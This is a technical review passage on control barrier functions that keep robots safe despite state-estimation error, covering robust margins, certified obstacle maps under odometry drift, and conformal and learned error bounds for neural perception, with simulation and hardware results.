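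The method can require large inputs. Near the edge where L_g h = ε, the input may have to be as large as the worst shortfall in the barrier condition divided by ε, or ten times the shortfall when ε = 0.1. The theory also covers only systems with one unlimited input, and the controller must start on a known side of the line L_g h = 0. In the simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues chose the side from the true initial state. If only the estimate were available, the error in L_g h could be as large as 1.25 in this example, so the estimate would not always be enough to determine the correct side.

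The remedy does not cover their scalar example. There L_g h = −2x, so keeping it positive means keeping x negative. The barrier h may then require a push to the right, away from −1, while the second barrier limits pushes to the right because they bring x toward zero. The two can conflict, and the paper's theorems exclude this case. The method suits tasks like staying out of an obstacle, where moving away on the chosen side satisfies every barrier at once, but not staying inside a bounded region.

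### Designing without an error bound

Every method so far needs to know how wrong the estimate can be. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, remove this requirement from the design of the controller. Their robust CBF (R-CBF) adds a margin to the ordinary condition:

L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ γ_1‖L_g h‖ + γ_2‖L_g h‖².

The filter evaluates this at the estimate. In the safety argument, a wrong estimate amounts to a wrong input. The controller applies k(x̂) instead of k(x), and the margin absorbs the difference. If the difference never exceeds γ_1, the original safe set is forward invariant. If it can reach a larger value D, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set. With α(h) = h, that set is h ≥ −(D − γ_1)²/(4γ_2), so for γ_1 = γ_2 = 1 and D = 2 the state may go as far as h = −0.25, which is a collision if h = 0 is a wall.

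The margin is zero where L_g h is zero, so with unlimited inputs an R-CBF exists whenever an ordinary CBF does. The main theorem also applies to bounded safe sets, which Agrawal and Panagou's assumption excludes. But finding out which set is safe still requires the error bound. For instance, if the controller's output changes by at most 5 per unit of error and γ_1 = 1, the original set is safe for errors up to 0.2.

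Raising γ_1 and γ_2 does not always help, because a stronger margin can make the controller more sensitive to small changes in the estimate. It also makes the system overly conservative. In a simulation of a wheeled robot in a corridor, an ordinary filter failed with errors as small as 0.1. With γ_1 = γ_2 = 2, the robot was safe at that error but stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following its path.

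In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues adjust the two parameters while the robot moves. They sample states near the estimate, measure how much the control input varies among them, and choose the parameters that minimize the predicted enlargement of the safe set. They ran the method on a tracked robot that located itself with a camera and motion sensors. The adjustment makes the robot less cautious, but it again requires an error bound, which sets how far from the estimate to sample. The predicted enlargement is also an approximation, because the largest variation in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum.

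### Motors with limits

Theorem 3 assumes that the inputs have no limits. In the cart example of the previous section, Approach 2 required an acceleration of −0.32 or less. If the brakes could deliver only −0.2, the quadratic program would have no solution. The barrier function also requires strong brakes, since a cart moving at 5 m/s on the edge of the safe set has to decelerate at 5 m/s². Agrawal's thesis treats input limits in a separate section, where he builds a smaller inner set that the available inputs can keep the system in.

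The output-feedback backup CBFs of van Wijk and colleagues respect such limits, but the tube around the predicted path can become very wide because their general error bound grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. For a cart and a 2-second prediction, the bound grows by a factor of 7.4, while the error itself can grow by a factor of at most 2.4. Van Wijk and colleagues use a tighter bound for linear systems.

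Van Wijk and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a double integrator with a limited input stayed within its position limits. In the other, a spacecraft with small thrusters had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second. It exceeded that limit with a standard backup filter that used the estimate as the true state, but not with the new filter. Neither test is a complete check of the theory, because they left out a required term for the double integrator and assumed the spacecraft's error bound instead of deriving it.

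### Estimating only what the filter needs

Mousavi and colleagues use functional observers, which estimate only the combinations of state variables that appear in the barrier condition. This can work even when the sensors can never reveal the full state.

Their example is a linear model of an aircraft's rolling and yawing motion, with sensors chosen so that they cannot detect one component of the motion. The filter must keep the sideslip angle within 0.25 degrees, while the pilot's command alone would take it to about 1.45 degrees. With barrier gains of 2 and 4, the undetected component affects the barrier condition, and the estimation error can shrink no faster than e^(−1.39t). Changing the first gain from 2 to 1.39 cancels that component's effect, so the filter can calculate what it needs from the current sensor reading, without an observer. Both designs kept the sideslip within its limit.

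The model leaves out disturbances and sensor noise. This matters most for the design without an observer, because its direct calculation would pass any sensor noise into the barrier condition, whereas an observer smooths its measurements over time.

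## What does the approach demand of maps and learned perception?

Agrawal and Panagou's 2022 paper contains no learned component. Its observers are explicit equations, so any lesson for cameras and neural networks is an inference. A learned perception module, a trained model that turns images or other sensor data into a state estimate, would have to do what a bounded-error observer does and supply a set that contains the true state at every moment. The set must contain the true state along the path the robot actually takes, and the controller chooses that path and therefore which images the camera records. Even with a low average error on a test set, a network may be accurate to 5 centimeters in the middle of a corridor, where its developers collected their data, and off by half a meter beside the wall, where a safety filter has steered the robot.

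One could treat the network's output as the paper's measurement y. The network's error then replaces v(t), and the limit v̄ has to cover the worst error at every state the robot reaches.

### Requirements that run backwards

In his thesis, Agrawal argues that engineers should design the whole system by working backwards with safety constraints, from the controller to the planner to perception, even though information runs the other way. If a planner assumes that it knows the exact position and size of every obstacle, but the perception module builds a probabilistic map, the safety guarantee can fail even when both modules work perfectly. Agrawal adds that the constraints should restrict the robot only when safety requires it, since a robot could trivially stay safe by never moving.

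Agrawal is skeptical of end-to-end systems, in which developers train a single model to do perception, planning and control. They can check such a system only in the finite number of scenarios they simulate, so he concludes that the guarantees are often probabilistic. Even 3,000 test runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about one in 1,000, and only for conditions like those in the tests. The same objection applies to a learned perception module inside a modular system, but that module outputs a quantity such as a position. Engineers can compare this output with the true value, and the controller can allow for its error.

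### Maps that shrink

Agrawal and Panagou have extended the approach to one part of perception, the obstacle map. A robot without GPS often estimates its position by adding up small movements estimated from successive camera images. The errors also add up, causing odometry drift. A robot whose position estimate has drifted marks walls in the wrong places and marks the space in front of them as free. When it later checks whether a spot is free, it may look up the wrong part of the map.

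*Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct map as one in which every point marked free is actually free, with positions measured from where the robot is now. The map around the robot can stay correct even as total drift grows without limit, because each region is affected only by the error accumulated since the camera last saw it.

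To keep the map correct, Panagou and Agrawal shrink the free region at every camera frame by the possible error in the latest movement estimate. Enlarging the obstacles would eventually fill the whole map with obstacles. A free region that shrinks to nothing becomes unknown, and the camera can add it again later. The method needs the estimated movement between frames and its covariance Σ, a matrix that describes the likely size and direction of the error. It assumes that after each movement the true position of any mapped point lies within an ellipsoid around its estimated position. A factor κ scales the ellipsoid.

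There are versions for two common kinds of map. Safe flight corridors represent free space as overlapping convex polyhedra. At each frame the algorithm moves every polyhedron by the estimated movement and then pushes each face inward by

ρ = max over the corners of the face of √(aᵀΣ_c a),

where a is the unit vector perpendicular to the face and Σ_c describes the ellipsoid at corner c. Checking the corners is enough because the polyhedron is convex.

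A distance field stores, for each point on a grid, the distance to the nearest obstacle. The algorithm subtracts the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid at that point from this distance. Moving one meter changes the distance to the nearest obstacle by at most one meter, so the reduced value cannot be an overestimate. This is the same step as subtracting γ_h M(t) in Approach 1, with γ_h = 1.

Rotation errors affect distant points more. One of the noise levels in the paper's simulations is Σ = 10⁻⁶ times the identity matrix. At that level, with κ = 2, the reduction is 2 millimeters per frame for a point 1 meter away and 4.5 millimeters for a point 3 meters away. At 30 frames a second, a point 3 meters from a stationary robot and 1 meter from the nearest obstacle drops out of the certified region after about 7.5 seconds, unless the camera sees it again.

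The paper states that the ellipsoid contains the true point with 97% probability when κ = 2, but by its own formula that value gives only 43%, and 97% requires a κ of about 9. This discrepancy matters less than it might because the reductions add up in full from frame to frame, while independent random errors partly cancel. After 100 frames with κ = 2, the total reduction is about 14 standard deviations of the accumulated error. This excess reduction also helps explain why the free region shrinks so fast. If the errors are all in the same direction, they do not cancel, and most of the excess disappears.

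### What certification costs

The simulations used eight scenes from Replica, a collection of detailed 3D models of indoor spaces. The table gives ranges across the eight scenes and volumes averaged over them.

| Map | Obstacle points wrongly inside free space | Deepest error (mm) | Volume marked free (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, ordinary | 7–19% | 85–191 | 41.8 |
| Corridors, last 2 seconds only | 0.02–0.9% | 9–22 | 7.7 |
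| Corridors, certified | 0.0002–0.005% | 0–1.7 | 5.8 |
| Distance field, ordinary | 35–62% | 407–991 | 72.5 |
| Distance field, within 3 meters only | 5–34% | 312–564 | 36.1 |
| Distance field, certified | 0.01–2.4% | 66–141 | 10.3 |

Certification removes nearly all the errors, along with about 86% of the volume that the ordinary maps mark as free, though some of that volume was never free. For corridors, the crude rule of forgetting everything older than two seconds comes fairly close to certification in removing errors and keeps a third more space. But someone has to choose the cutoff by hand, and the right value depends on how fast the robot drifts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the truncated noise model, the 2-centimeter grid of the distance field, and flaws in the scans near thin objects such as chair legs. They drew the simulated drift from a normal distribution,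 as the method assumes, so these results test the geometry but provide little evidence about real odometry.

The rover trial is more realistic. An operator who could see only the rover's camera feed and its map drove it through a narrow tunnel, explored the area beyond, and then reversed back toward the tunnel. The camera faced away from the tunnel on the return, so the rover relied on its old map. A safety filter predicted the rover's motion half a second ahead and stopped it if it would leave the free region. With the ordinary map, the rover hit an obstacle while the display showed it in the middle of the tunnel. With the certified map, it stopped 15 centimeters short of the obstacle, but could not return through the tunnel. Further trials had similar results.

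Even here, the certificate depended on a guess about how the rover's position errors were correlated. The method needs the uncertainty of each movement, but the rover's odometry software reported only the uncertainty accumulated since the start. The team derived the uncertainty of each movement by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between the errors in successive position estimates. In a one-dimensional version of the calculation, a slightly higher correlation of 0.999 would make the estimated error per frame about three times smaller. Agrawal and colleagues call on developers of odometry software to report the uncertainty of each movement. They also assume that obstacles stay still and that the camera detects every obstacle in view, although depth cameras often miss glass.

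The robot loses less space where it keeps seeing its surroundings. In a room of about 40 by 20 meters, the farthest certified point was typically about 12 meters away, beyond the 8-meter range of the depth data. The certified area was similar to that of a map that discarded everything beyond 8 meters.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest combining certified maps with gatekeeper, a planning layer from Agrawal's thesis. An ordinary planner proposes a route using the full, uncertified map. Gatekeeper commits the robot to that route only if both the route and a backup maneuver that brings the robot safely to a stop stay inside the certified free region. Until a new route passes this check, the robot keeps following the last one that did.

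### Bounding a network's error

For a neural network there is usually no equation from which to derive an error bound. The measurement-robust CBFs of Dean and colleagues show what a controller could do with a bound if it had one. They add a margin to the barrier condition at the estimate:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − (a(y) + b(y)‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

If the estimation error is at most ε(y), then a(y) is ε(y) times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of L_f h and α(h), and b(y) is ε(y) times the Lipschitz constant of L_g h. Suppose a camera and a network could estimate both the position and the velocity of the cart from the earlier sections, with a total error of at most 0.1. Then a is 0.24, and b is zero because L_g h is constant. At the earlier estimate of position 1.5 and velocity 0.1, the largest allowed acceleration drops from 0.30 to 0.06.

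The guarantee is worst-case, but it assumes that the error bound ε(y) is known and correct. Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that earlier researchers validated such bounds with simple regression models or constant offsets, and that deep networks are much more prone to large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Conformal prediction uses data to bound a network's error. Suppose engineers run the network on 99 readings for which they know the true state, and record the errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99. The method works for any network and any shape of noise. But the 95% is an average over the calibration data, so if that data mixes many states, the bound could hold 95% of the time overall and still fail every time in one corner of a room.

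In 2023, Yang, Pappas and colleagues addressed this in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* by calibrating separately at each point of a grid covering the state space. They took the largest of these bounds, added an allowance for the gaps between grid points, and used the total in a measurement-robust CBF. This requires many readings at each grid point, for instance from a simulator. With ten points per state variable, three variables need 1,000 grid points and six need a million.

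Their guarantee also weakens with time. The controller holds each input for a short interval and then takes a new reading. If the error bound fails with probability q, each interval is safe with probability at least 1 − q, but the guarantee for m intervals is only (1 − q)^m. In their test, a simulated one-tenth-scale car drove down a 1.5-meter-wide hallway using laser range readings, with q = 0.25. After ten intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety is below 6%. Their update rule and the car's speed limits imply intervals of at most 7 milliseconds, so a 30-second run has over 4,200 intervals and a guarantee of practically zero. Yet 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 for an ordinary filter, because an error beyond the bound rarely causes a crash. To guarantee 95% safety over such a run, q would have to be about 0.000012, which would require more than 80,000 calibration readings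 at every grid point.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Conformal coverage also depends on new readings coming from the same distribution as the calibration data, so a change of lighting or a new kind of obstacle can void it. Yun and Azizan's filter therefore widens its margin when an input looks unfamiliar. It scores each input's uncertainty using either the disagreement among five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or SCOD, which compares the input with a compressed summary of what the network learned in training. On familiar data, Yun and Azizan discard readings with unusual scores and find the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score among the rest. In operation, the filter multiplies this ratio by the current score and uses the result as ε(y) in a measurement-robust CBF.

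They trained a network for a simulated car on small round obstacles and tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs per filter. With an ordinary filter, the car collided in 18% of runs. With either version of the new filter, it never collided, but it got stuck in 66% of runs with the ensemble version and 4% with the SCOD version. In a simulation of a four-legged robot in fog, the robot using the ordinary filter collided in 97 of 100 runs, while the robot using the new filters never collided.

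The evidence for safety is entirely empirical, and the margins were not valid error bounds. In the car test, the SCOD version's intervals contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time and the true heading 54% of the time. The car still avoided every obstacle, but a controller like Agrawal and Panagou's could not use those intervals as an uncertainty set.

### Errors that depend on the state

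A network's accuracy often varies with the robot's position. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, model this with a measurement error that grows in proportion to the quantity measured. A modified extended Kalman filter tracks a belief, here the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over possible states. The barrier function applies to the belief and requires the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes to stay within the safety limit, which keeps the probability of a violation below 0.1% as long as the belief is accurate. A new measurement can still make the belief jump out of its safe set, and the theory bounds the probability of that.

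In one simulation, a system had to stay below a position of 5 while its controller pushed it toward 6, with a sensor that read about 10% too high. The new filter let the true position reach 4.96. A filter that assumed fixed noise stopped the system at 4.64, which was safe but more cautious than necessary. That filter would have let the system pass the limit if the sensor had read 10% too low. In a second simulation, with a vehicle following a wavy path, the fixed-noise filter failed in about 14% of runs and the new filter in none. Both simulations generated noise that matched the model, and neither included a neural network.

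Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, represent the belief by samples, so it can be lopsided or have several peaks. Their guarantee is also probabilistic, and it still holds under a limited mismatch between the estimated and true distributions. If the acceptable risk is 10% and the mismatch could add 4 percentage points, one version of the filter uses a target of 6%. The mismatch has to be smaller than the acceptable risk, and its limit has to be known in advance. For a network processing an unfamiliar scene, that limit is as hard to obtain as an error bound.

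### Learning inside the safety filter

Panagou's group has also used a learned model within the controller, though not for perception. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) consider candidate settings for α, the function that determines how cautious the filter is. They train an ensemble of networks to predict how safe each candidate is over a short horizon. The system rejects a candidate if the networks' predictions disagree by more than a threshold set using conformal prediction.

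In August 2026, Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, went further and let a network set the safety margin. They start from a filter without learning, the DMR-CBF, which requires

min over s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where s ranges over every state in the uncertainty set. The filter takes the worst case for the part without the input but evaluates the gain only at the estimate. It therefore avoids the hesitation of methods that need one input to suit every possible state, which can stall when the robot might be on either side of an obstacle's center line. The price is that the true gain may differ from the estimated one. After choosing an input, the controller can check whether the slack in the constraint covers the largest possible difference. If it does, the barrier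 condition holds at the true state.

That check will rarely succeed when the filter has to change the desired input, because the filter's minimal correction leaves no slack. The check then passes only if no state in the uncertainty set has a less favorable gain than the estimate. This condition holds for the cart, whose gain is constant, but not in general for a robot steering around an obstacle.

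The learned version, the NMR-CBF, replaces the minimization with a network that takes the estimate and its error bound and outputs a margin. Rober and colleagues first train the network to imitate the DMR-CBF, then refine it on simulated runs, penalizing collisions and unnecessary changes to the desired input. The NMR-CBF has no formal guarantee. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per method at the higher of two reported error levels, there were no collisions under either the DMR-CBF or the NMR-CBF. Quadrotors collided in 17.7% of flights with an ordinary filter and in 15.7% with the adaptive method of Daş and colleagues. The method of Tan and colleagues also had no collisions, but 2% of its flights ran out of time and each step took 45 milliseconds, compared with 0.57 milliseconds for the NMR-CBF.

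On a real four-legged robot, the learned filter avoided both obstacles in all ten runs, while an ordinary filter collided in three of ten. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The robot underestimated the distance it had traveled by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 centimeters. They had measured the drift in earlier test runs and set the filter's error bound to cover both errors, so even the learned filter depended on a bound that people supplied.
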